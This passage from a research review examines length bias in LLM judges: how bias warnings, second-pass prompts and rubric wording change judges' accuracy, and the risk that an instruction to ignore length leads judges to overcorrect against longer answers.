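| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

With the warning, Claude gave six more correct answers out of 500, while gpt-oss-120b gave three fewer and Gemma five fewer. The warning worked far better against other biases. For example, when wrong answers came with invented academic citations, it raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a general warning is not enough for biases that depend on an answer's content, such as length bias.

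The second pass helped all three judges, Gemma most. For Claude, much of the benefit depended on the prompt mentioning length. When the second-pass prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", Claude's accuracy was 94.8%, barely higher than with the standard prompt. When the prompt listed seven possible biases, including length, accuracy was 97.8%.

Naming length may have helped the judge find its mistakes, or it may have pushed the judge towards shorter answers. The test is designed to detect a preference for longer answers, so either change would raise accuracy. Yin and colleagues don't report a matching test in which the longer answer is correct.

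#### The risk of overcorrection

An instruction to ignore length overcorrects if it makes the judge penalise longer answers. This may be why the 2026 models in Lukassen and colleagues' study penalised padding, but the researchers did not test the models without the instruction, so the models might have penalised padding anyway. Fein and colleagues suspect that training data, rather than a prompt, causes a similar overcorrection in reward models.

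A more precise instruction might carry less risk. In one rubric, Jayarao and colleagues tell the judge to penalise "padding/verbosity without value" and not to use length as a tie-breaker. The judge can still reward a longer answer for its extra content. But they tested their rubrics only on ordinary answer pairs, so the effect on length bias is unknown.

None of these studies tests whether an instruction to ignore length makes judges undervalue useful detail. A researcher could test this by running both of Soumik's kinds of pair with and without the instruction. If the instruction worked, the score on expanded answers would move closer to zero and judges would still prefer complete answers to truncated ones. If judges began choosing the truncated answers more often, the instruction would have replaced the original length bias with a bias toward shorter answers.
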